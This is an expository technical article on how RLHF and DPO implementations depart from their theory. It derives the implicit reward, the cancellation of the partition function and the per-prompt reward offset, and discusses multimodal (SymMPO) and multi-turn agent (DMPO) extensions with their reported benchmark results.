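# How RLHF and DPO implementations depart from their theory, and what the learned reward then represents

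## What does the theory say the learned reward is?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to what people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and further training makes the language model more likely to write responses that score well. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude used this method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

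Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but has no separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that one can write the reward as a simple function of the language model's probabilities, so fitting the language model to the comparisons also fits a reward. The method spread quickly. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

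The subtitle summarises a theorem that holds only under certain conditions. Practitioners routinely drop, replace or estimate terms in its derivation, and the reward read from the trained model may then differ from the one behind the labellers' choices. Working out which of these changes are harmless requires the derivation, which is about a page of algebra.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They give this model a prompt x, sample two responses, and ask a person which is better. Each comparison yields a triple of the prompt, the preferred response y_w (w for "winning"), and the rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). Developers first fit a reward model to these triples, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores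 highly.

Fitting a reward to choices requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

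Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a larger gap makes the higher-reward response more likely to be preferred.

If a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, then under the Bradley–Terry model labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73%, and A to C 88%. Rewards of 101, 100 and 99 would produce the same percentages. The formula contains only differences between rewards, so no number of comparisons between responses to one prompt can determine the offset, a number added to the reward of every response to that prompt.

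The reward model itself is normally a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

over the triples, which is maximum-likelihood estimation: it finds the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. The offset stays undetermined, so developers have to settle it by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier teams shifted the rewards to average zero, in order to reduce their variance.

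### The penalised objective and its optimum

In this literature a language model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over the responses y to a prompt x. Training the policy for reward alone would be risky. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and a policy that chases the top score can collapse onto one answer. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model π_ref, ordinarily the SFT model:

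(average of r(x,y) over responses from π) − β KL(π||π_ref).

KL(π||π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, which earlier researchers had found before DPO. Both parts of the objective are averages over the same distribution, so for one prompt they combine into a single sum:

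Σ π(y|x) × (r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))).

Writing r(x,y) as β log exp(r(x,y)/β) and collecting the logarithms gives

−β Σ π(y|x) × log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ).

The quantity under π(y|x) in that fraction is almost a probability distribution. It is never negative, but it need not add up to one. Dividing by its total repairs that. The total is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

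and the repaired distribution is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π_r the whole objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π||π_r).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy being trained, so the objective can rise only if the divergence from π_r shrinks. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimum. It is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

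Suppose the reference model in the three-response example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 1.733 | 1 (before rounding) |

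The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.742 and a penalty of 0.192, for a net score of 0.550, the logarithm of 1.733. The unchanged reference model scores 0.300. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 1 but has a penalty of 0.693, so its net score is 0.307, barely above the reference model's.

The sum Z(x) is easy to compute by hand for three responses, but impractical for real text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which it builds text) can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and Z(x) has a term for each. RLHF systems avoid the sum by approaching the optimum through trial and error. They sample responses from the current policy, score them, subtract the penalty and adjust the policy, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

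### How the partition function cancels

DPO starts from the same optimum and runs the formula backwards. Taking the logarithm of π_r and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The log-ratio is cheap to compute for any given response. The term with Z(x) is not, but it is identical for every response to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of rewards:

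r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)

= β log(π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − β log Z(x)

= β log(π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel exactly. There is no approximation at this step, and none of the 10⁴⁷⁰ terms needs computing. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains only the optimal policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues then put a trainable policy π in place of the unknown optimum and fitted it by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the average over the data of

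−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The DPO loss is the same as the reward model's loss, with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward model's output. That quantity is the implicit reward. Lambert remarks that DPO is a reward model at its core, though people often mistake it for a way of training a policy directly. The code is short. For each pair, it needs four log-probabilities, those of the preferred and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model, and then some subtraction and a logistic function.

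Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the rejected response y_l, with a weight of β σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks towards zero when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

In the example, training begins with the policy equal to the reference model. Every implicit reward is then zero, the predicted preference for A over B is 50%, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Over many comparisons of A with B, the average loss is lowest, at 0.582, when the implicit rewards differ by 1 and the predicted preference is 73%. Widening the gap further would lower the loss on the comparisons that A won, but would raise it by a larger total amount on the 27% that B won. The labellers' disagreement therefore fixes the size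 of the reward difference. If they had chosen A every time, the loss would keep falling however far the gap widened.

### One reward out of many

Preference comparisons don't determine the reward's offset, but the implicit reward has a specific value for each response. Some rule must therefore fix the offset, and the DPO paper derives that rule.

The DPO paper defines two reward functions r and r′ as equivalent when r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. Its first lemma is that equivalent rewards produce the same distribution of preferences under Bradley–Terry and under Plackett–Luce, its extension from pairs to rankings. This holds because the factor exp(f(x)) cancels. The second lemma is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, because exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) and the normaliser Z(x), and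 so cancels too. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal f(x), but the optimal policy does not depend on it.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, every equivalence class contains a reward of the implicit form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from an arbitrary reward r. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the same class, and by the formula of the previous step it equals β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

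Each class contains only one such reward. If two of them differed by f(x), their policies would satisfy π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Both policies must sum to one over all responses, so exp(f(x)/β) is 1 and f(x) is 0. Substituting the implicit reward into the partition function gives Σ π(y|x), which is also 1. DPO's parameterisation therefore selects, from each class, the reward whose partition function equals one.

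For the three responses, the selected rewards are the true rewards minus log Z, which is 0.55, giving 0.450 for A, −0.550 for B and −1.550 for C. The gaps of 1 between neighbours are unchanged, as is everything else that comparisons can measure. If the true rewards had been 101, 100 and 99, log Z would have been 100.55 and the implicit rewards would have been the same.

An implicit reward of zero means that the trained model is exactly as likely to write the response as the reference model was. B has a true reward of 0 but an implicit reward of −0.55, because training lowered its probability from 0.3 to 0.173 in favor of A, which was better. The implicit reward is zero when the true reward equals β log Z(x), a kind of soft average of the true rewards under the reference model. Here that average is 0.55, between the plain average of 0.3 and the maximum of 1. A negative implicit reward therefore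 means that a response is worse than the soft average for its prompt, but if the prompt is easy, the response may still be very good.

The result also runs from policy to reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states as a lemma that a policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward. This holds for any policy that gives nonzero probability to the same responses as the reference model, however it was trained. Even a randomly damaged model would be optimal for the reward computed from it. The existence of an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that the reward resembles anything a labeller preferred. That evidence has to come from the training, which is where the conditions matter.

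### The conditions

In theory, DPO and two-stage RLHF agree under a weak condition. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that they have the same optimal policy if some reward function minimises the reward-model loss. Every policy is optimal for some reward, and the policy's DPO loss equals that reward's reward-model loss. If a policy had a lower DPO loss than the two-stage policy, its reward would therefore have a lower reward-model loss than the minimum, which is impossible.

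The claim that the learned reward agrees with the labellers' true reward is a stronger one. Its derivation assumes six conditions, and practice violates or can violate each of them.

- People choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with one reward function for everybody. Annotators in fact differ, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that treating their preferences as uniform often skews the model towards the majority.
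- The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, since otherwise the two copies of β log Z(x) would be different numbers. Pairwise datasets meet this condition, but pointwise methods, whose loss uses one scored response at a time, have no second copy to cancel the first.
- The reference model in the loss is the right one: it is the model that the penalty refers to, it gives every response some probability, and in the DPO paper's outline it also wrote the pairs. Developers commonly reuse pairs from elsewhere; for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, Lambert reports, the preferred responses came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from its 0.6-billion-parameter sibling.
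- The data contain enough comparisons of all responses that the policy might give. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of them, often with two responses to a prompt and a single label.
- The policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. Actual networks cannot, because, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out, they have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response.
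- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss. In practice developers stop early, often after a single pass through the data, and add regularisers such as weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero.

Even the original experiments did not fully meet the third condition. Rafailov and colleagues trained one of their models on Anthropic's dialogue data, whose responses came from a large model that they could not identify. They instead fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses and used that as π_ref, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

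*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that broad coverage of the possible responses in the data is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee on DPO's performance. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that a policy can minimise the DPO loss and still distribute probability arbitrarily over responses missing from the data. When the pairs come from a different language model, the bound on how fast learning can go depends on that model's coverage, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026).

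Sample size matters separately from coverage, because two methods with the same solution can need very different amounts of data to reach it. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) constructed a case with a sparse true reward in which two-stage RLHF needs significantly fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a useful reward.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, would add a seventh condition. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough for the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response in every pair the higher probability. Suppose A is preferred to B, but the reference model is five times as likely to write B. With β = 1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.72, so the optimal policy still writes B nearly twice as often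 as A, even though the DPO loss has gone down and the implicit reward correctly ranks A above B.

That limitation does not seem to be a gap between DPO and RLHF. The Bradley–Terry model requires the preferred response to have the higher reward but places no requirement on its probability. The identity linking reward differences to log-ratios, which Yang and colleagues themselves state, holds for any reference model with positive probabilities. Under exact optimisation, both methods reach the same policy, which prefers B. In practice, implicit reward and probability can order responses differently, so ranking them correctly by implicit reward does not ensure that they are ranked correctly by probability.

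The equivalence between DPO and RLHF depends on exact optimisation. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this condition on a problem with three responses. They trained one policy with the DPO loss and another with the RLHF objective and the true reward, and the two policies were practically identical. When they added the same weight-decay penalty to both losses, the policies differed, and the gap became considerable as the penalty grew. The same policy minimises both original losses, but the losses have different slopes around it, so a constraint that keeps training from reaching that policy can lead to a different result for each loss.

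Optimising harder would make things worse on much of the available data. When each pair has a single label, the recorded preference rate is 100%, and the loss falls towards its limit as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. Hu and colleagues show that the exact minimiser is then independent of π_ref for every value of β, so the penalty that motivated the derivation has no effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises a related worry that Azar and colleagues raised in 2023: without a separately fitted reward model, DPO loses a source of regularisation and may drift towards policies that always give the same answer. If DPO models trained on such data still stay near their reference model, Hu and colleagues attribute this to implicit constraints such as early stopping, which are the same departures from exact optimisation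 that break the proof.

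## When does the constant added to each prompt's rewards matter?

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt scores of 2 and 1, and two responses to another prompt scores of 7 and 6. A second reward model gives the same scores for the first prompt but 0 and −1 for the second. The gap is 1 in every pair, so both models predict that labellers will choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time. The two models fit any data equally well as long as each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt.

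A developer then keeps only responses that score above 3, perhaps to fine-tune another model on them. With the first reward model, the filter keeps both responses to the second prompt, including the one that labellers usually reject, and neither response to the first. With the second reward model, it keeps nothing. The comparisons give no reason to favour either result.

### Uses that depend on the offset

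The constant does not affect many uses of a reward model. Ranking the responses to one prompt, picking the best of several samples and finding the KL-penalised optimum all depend only on reward differences within a prompt. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts the final reward of a coding agent's attempts while they are still running, proves this for groups of attempts at one task. Subtracting the group's mean score removes a shared offset exactly, and selecting the top k attempts depends only on the order of the scores.

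Comparing two policies on the same prompts is also safe, because the offsets change both average rewards by the same amount. Comparing rewards across prompts is unsafe, because the offsets can differ from prompt to prompt. Responses to the second prompt score much higher than responses to the first under the first reward model, but lower under the second. A report of average reward by topic, meant to show where a language model is weak, could therefore reflect differences in the offsets instead.

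Several rewards can safely be combined in a weighted sum, since their offsets add up to another offset. With other combinations, an offset can change the ranking even within one prompt. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 1 and 3. The sums are 2 and 4, and adding 5 to both safety scores leaves B ahead by the same 2 points. A developer who wants to rule out responses that fail on either count might instead take the lower of the two scores, which gives A 0 and B 1. After the same shift in the safety scores, A has 2 and B has 1, so the ranking has reversed. If scores are capped, an offset can matter even with a single reward. A cap of 3 doesn't change scores of 0 and −1, but adding 7 to both makes them 7 and 6, which the cap turns into a tie.

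The offset can also mislead people who audit a reward model for bias. Suppose both responses to the first prompt are 100 tokens long and both responses to the second are 300, so the comparisons contain no information about length. Yet a straight line fitted to the scores 2, 1, 7 and 6 rises by 2.5 points per 100 tokens, and one fitted to 2, 1, 0 and −1 falls by 1 point per 100 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* observes more generally that a prompt-only shift changes the measured reliance on features such as length but not the optimal policy, and proposes a centred measure that avoids the problem.

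A trained reward model outputs a particular offset for each prompt. Because the loss doesn't depend on this offset, its value comes from the network's initialisation and from how the network generalises between prompts. The offset may track something sensible, such as how easy the prompt is to answer well, but fitting the comparisons well is not evidence that it does.

### One bias for all prompts, or one for each?

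In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers normalised the trained reward model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries had a mean score of 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, explains that the reward model's loss does not change when the rewards shift by a constant, so the team added a bias that set the mean score of the labellers' demonstrations to 0 before starting reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons, but none of these compares responses to different prompts.

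A single bias moves every score by the same amount. If the demonstrations for the two example prompts scored 1.5 and 6.5, the bias would be −4, and the scores would become −2 and −3 for the first prompt and 3 and 2 for the second. Zero is now the average demonstration score over the dataset, but the 5-point gap between the prompts is still arbitrary.

Rafailov and colleagues give a stronger-sounding version of this convention in the DPO paper, where they describe a mean reward of zero "for all x". Their formula, however, averages over prompts as well as responses, so "all x" has nothing to refer to. If the words are right, each prompt's rewards are centred separately, and both example prompts end up with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The result is instead the single bias of the two earlier papers if the formula is right. The words fit the stated purpose of reducing variance better, because subtracting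 one number from every reward leaves the variance unchanged. In the example, the variance is 6.5 before and after a global shift, and 0.25 after centring each prompt separately.

The constant matters when someone uses a published reward model as an absolute scale. Under the InstructGPT convention, a score above zero does not mean that a response beats the demonstration for its own prompt. One can test that by subtracting the demonstration's score from the response's score and checking whether the difference, which the comparisons do identify, is above zero. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses a similar comparison during training. It attributes unstable training partly to scalar rewards that are poorly calibrated across prompts, and replaces them with the estimated chance that a response beats a ground-truth answer to the same prompt. A response identical to that answer gets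 exactly 0.5 for every prompt.

### Why a baseline changes the noise but not the optimum

The DPO paper also gives the offset a role in the stability of reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues write the RLHF objective with the normalising term included, as the average over the policy's responses of

r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The paper calls β log Z(x), the soft average from the previous section, the soft value function of the reference policy. Removing this term doesn't change the optimal policy, but according to the paper, it could give the gradient estimates high variance and make learning unstable.

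Policy-gradient methods sample responses, multiply each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and average the results. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from every reward for a prompt changes the expected value of that average by b(x) times the expected gradient of log π(y|x). This expected gradient is zero because it equals the gradient of Σ π(y|x), which is always 1. The baseline still changes what each sample contributes to the average.

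Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, A and B, with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The table shows what one sampled response contributes to the gradient under several versions of the same reward, with β = 1 and the policy still equal to the reference model.

| Rewards of A and B | Estimate from a sampled A | Estimate from a sampled B | Average | Standard deviation |
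|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 3.5 | −3 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 and 6, minus log Z (6.62) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With rewards of 7 for A and 6 for B, a sampled B pushes the policy hard towards B, even though B is worse. The net push towards A is small and appears only in the average over many samples. Subtracting log Z makes both samples push towards A.

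Earlier RLHF systems subtracted the reward of one human-written completion as a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as a rough version of subtracting β log Z(x), "essentially a single sample Monte-Carlo estimate of the normalizing term". Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses from the reference model. Estimating it from a single response y′ gives exp(r(x,y′)/β), and β times the logarithm of that is r(x,y′).

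This estimate is loose because a human wrote the completion, rather than the reference model, although supervised fine-tuning trains that model to imitate such text. Even a true sample would give an estimate that is too low on average. In the previous section's three-response example, single samples give 1, 0 or −1 with a mean of 0.3, while the correct value is 0.55. These errors do not affect the optimum, because subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt does not change the average gradient. The summarisation and InstructGPT papers describe setting the mean score over all human texts to zero, whereas a one-sample estimate for each prompt would require subtracting the score of that prompt's own completion.

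In those systems, the value network could absorb the offsets instead. PPO trains this network to predict the reward from the prompt and the tokens so far, and subtracts its prediction from the reward. Both teams initialised the network from the reward model, so it started with some information about each prompt's typical score. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that this is an unnecessary burden, because the value network has to learn a scale that contains no information about preferences. They also note that PPO can reach different policies from two reward models that contain identical preference information. The exact gradient is the same for both, so the difference has to come from PPO's approximations. One of these is the clipping rule, which stops an update once a response's probability has moved far enough. The rule depends on whether the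 response did better or worse than the value network predicted, and an offset that the network has not absorbed can reverse that result.

Their alternative samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference in their rewards. It comes from the ordinary policy gradient with the policy's own average reward as the baseline, which rearranges into

Σ (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) π(y₂) ∇π(y₁),

summed over all pairs of responses. The offset now cancels in every sample and not merely on average. In Wu and colleagues' experiments the method achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO. A version of DPO that samples new pairs during training and labels them with a reward model is also unaffected by the offset, but it reached higher reward at a greater cost in divergence than PPO, so invariance alone did not make a method efficient.

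### Which rewards can preferences identify?

Even an infinite amount of data may fit many reward functions equally well, and the offset is one instance of this problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to decide when this is harmful. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate with unlimited sampling, and g(R) be what someone wants to compute from R. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). In the opening example, the two reward models produce the same comparisons and the same optimal policy, but different sets of responses score above 3. The comparisons are therefore sufficient for the policy but not for the filter.

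Their theorems concern agents that move through a sequence of states and collect a reward at each step. Potential shaping changes these rewards by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a complete trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. If the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is a single step, potential shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every response to that prompt.

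Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise, determine the reward up to potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state, plus arbitrary changes to transitions that can never occur. A trajectory's total reward is therefore known up to one constant shared across the entire problem. RLHF leaves a separate constant unknown for each prompt, because its labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, while the theorem allows comparisons between trajectories with different starting states.

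In principle, a few comparisons between responses to different prompts would distinguish the two sets of scores in the opening example. If labellers compared the better response to the first prompt with the better response to the second, they would prefer the first 0.7% of the time under the scores (2, 1) and (7, 6), and 88% of the time under (2, 1) and (0, −1). Only a constant shared by all the scores would then remain undetermined, and InstructGPT's single bias would fix it. However, people may not be able to judge consistently between, say, a good poem and a correct proof.

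When labellers can also compare fragments of trajectories, including empty ones, their choices determine the last constant too, because an empty fragment has a reward of zero by definition. Skalse and colleagues also confirm for trajectories that labellers' disagreement determines the size of reward differences, since choices without noise would reveal only the order of the rewards. These results assume unlimited data and labellers who follow the model exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions as limitations.

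*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes rewards that rank all policies the same way from rewards that only share their optimal policies, which is a weaker condition. Adding a constant that depends only on the prompt preserves the ranking of all policies by average reward, because it shifts every policy's average by the same amount. To compare two learned rewards directly, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) first converts each to a standard form that potential shaping cannot change. For single responses, the corresponding step is to centre the scores within each prompt. Without this step, two reward models that predict the same preferences can look very different.

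### Comparing the same response under two images

DPO avoids the offset because both responses in a pair share a prompt. Some extensions of DPO compare responses in different contexts, x₁ and x₂, and keep its loss. The difference in rewards is then u + c, where

u = β log(π(y₁|x₁)/π_ref(y₁|x₁)) − β log(π(y₂|x₂)/π_ref(y₂|x₂)),

c = β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂).

The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(u + c), where u is the gap between the implicit rewards. An implementation that copies DPO drops c and uses −log σ(u). If the first side wins a fraction p of the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at u = log(p/(1−p)) − c, while the loss without c is lowest at u = log(p/(1−p)). Dropping c therefore makes the fitted gap too large by c.

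Models that take images as well as text are a common case. They tend to describe things that are not in the picture, and one remedy is to train the model to assign a good description a higher probability given the original image than given an altered one. Suppose β = 1 and there are two possible descriptions, equally likely under the reference model for both images. The correct description has a reward of 2 with the original image and 0 with the altered one, while the other description has a reward of 1 with both. Then log Z is 1.62 for the original image and 0.62 for the altered one, so c = 1. The reward gap for the correct description is 2, so u should be 2 − 1 = 1, and the optimal policy writes that description 2.7 times as often with the original image as with the altered one. The shortened loss instead fits u = 2, which gives a ratio of 7.4.

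DPO can set the partition function Z to one by convention only because comparisons within a prompt cannot reveal the constant c. Comparisons across contexts can reveal c, so setting it to zero there is a substantive assumption about how people choose, which the convention does not justify. The trained policy cannot be used to recover c either, because its probabilities add up to one whatever the value of Z.

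*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) identifies this gap in several published methods and works out its effect on training. The full loss weights each pair's gradient by σ(−(u + c)), while the shortened loss weights it by σ(−u). At the start of training u is zero, so every pair gets a weight of 0.5 without c, but a pair with c = 1 should get 0.27 and a pair with c = −1 should get 0.73. In these datasets the original image is always preferred by construction, so neither loss has a finite minimum, and in practice c changes how large each pair's gradient is and how soon it becomes negligible. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained without c focus too much on uninformative images and too little on complex ones, though they did not test this by training a model with c restored.

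Their own method, SymMPO, rearranges the comparisons so that c never appears. For each image, it finds a similar one and obtains a correct response to the same question about each. The loss trains the model to prefer the first response given the first image and the second response given the second image. Each comparison now has a single context, so Z cancels as in ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues also add the standard DPO loss, a penalty for unequal reward gaps in the two comparisons, and a term that keeps the preferred responses likely. This last term uses the implicit reward of one response at a time, so Z does not cancel, and the title's "theory-consistent" does not apply to it.

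The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, on 21,400 image–question pairs with SymMPO, with DPO, and with mDPO. mDPO is an earlier method that contrasts images and drops c.

| Benchmark | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| MMStar, overall score | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
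| Object-HalBench, responses with hallucinations (lower is better) | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

SymMPO beat mDPO on all five benchmarks, and a 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Plain DPO, which does not contrast images, did best on Object-HalBench, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise about fine visual details in their training data. The gains cannot all be due to the partition function, because SymMPO also differs from mDPO in its data and its extra loss terms. Removing the symmetric comparisons raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 42.7% to 50.0%, a difference of seven of its 96 images. Removing the term that keeps the probability of preferred responses high raised the rate further, to 59.4%.

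### Comparing trajectories through different states

The same problem arises in another form with language-model agents. An agent shopping on a website acts, sees the result and acts again, and developers train it on pairs of whole trajectories. The two trajectories in a pair start from the same instruction but pass through different states after the first differing action. Applying DPO's formula separately at every step introduces a term β log Z(s) for each state s, and only the terms for states that both trajectories share cancel.

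This difficulty can be avoided if the environment always responds to an action in the same way. One can then treat the whole trajectory as a single long response and penalise its total divergence, so the only partition function is that of the opening instruction, which cancels. This argument fails if the environment responds at random, because the agent would have to choose the environment's replies as well as its own actions to achieve the ideal distribution over trajectories.

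Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty instead. Their method, DMPO, uses the occupancy measure d^π(s,a), the discounted share of time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s. The objective becomes

(average of r(s,a) under d^π) − β KL(d^π||d^ref),

where d^ref is the reference policy's occupancy measure. By the same algebra as before, the optimum is d^ref(s,a) exp(r(s,a)/β)/Z. Since the occupancy measure is one distribution over all combinations of state and action, there is only one Z, and it does not depend on the state.

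The constant still doesn't cancel when the two trajectories differ in length. Each step contributes a discounted copy of β log Z, so a trajectory of T steps contributes (1−γ^T)/(1−γ) copies. With γ = 0.9, five steps contribute 4.10 copies and ten contribute 6.51, leaving −2.42 β log Z inside the logistic function if the shorter trajectory wins. Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's reward by its own value of (1−γ^T)/(1−γ), so each side contains one copy and the two cancel. The division also changes the model of human choice. In the new model, labellers prefer the trajectory with the higher weighted average reward per step instead of the higher total. The cancellation depends on this assumption, and the paper offers no evidence that people choose this way.

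The environment's own probabilities drop out of the ratio d^π/d^ref, since they are the same for both policies. What remains is a DPO loss in which the log-ratio for the action at step t has a weight of

γ^t (1−γ^(T−t))/(1−γ^T),

counting from t = 0. The first action always has a weight of 1. In a five-step trajectory with γ = 0.9, the last has 0.16. Early actions count for more because they influence every later state. As γ approaches zero, only the first action matters and the loss reduces to single-turn DPO.

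Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is not exact in general. An agent's state contains its whole history, so the time it spends in one state limits the time it can spend in the next, and there may be no policy that produces the ideal occupancy measure. They describe DMPO as a good approximation and say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in every multi-turn environment.

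DMPO's measured advantage over DPO is mostly small. When the losing trajectories in the preference data included repeated actions and meaningless words, an agent built on Llama-2-7B-Chat earned an average reward of 0.666 with DMPO and 0.641 with DPO in the shopping environment WebShop. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it earned 0.584 with DMPO and 0.576 with DPO. DMPO did worse than DPO on familiar household tasks in ALFWorld, scoring 0.433 to DPO's 0.474. With cleaner data, the closest competitor was ETO, which repeatedly gathers new trajectories and trains on them with the DPO loss. DMPO scored 0.701 to ETO's 0.698 on WebShop, and 0.724 to 0.685 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks.

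A test of trajectory length bears more directly on the theory. When Shi and colleagues grouped the noisy data by length, DPO's performance fell quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held up. A leftover term that grows with the difference in length would produce this result, but so would DMPO's low weight on late actions if most of the repetition and nonsense comes late. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

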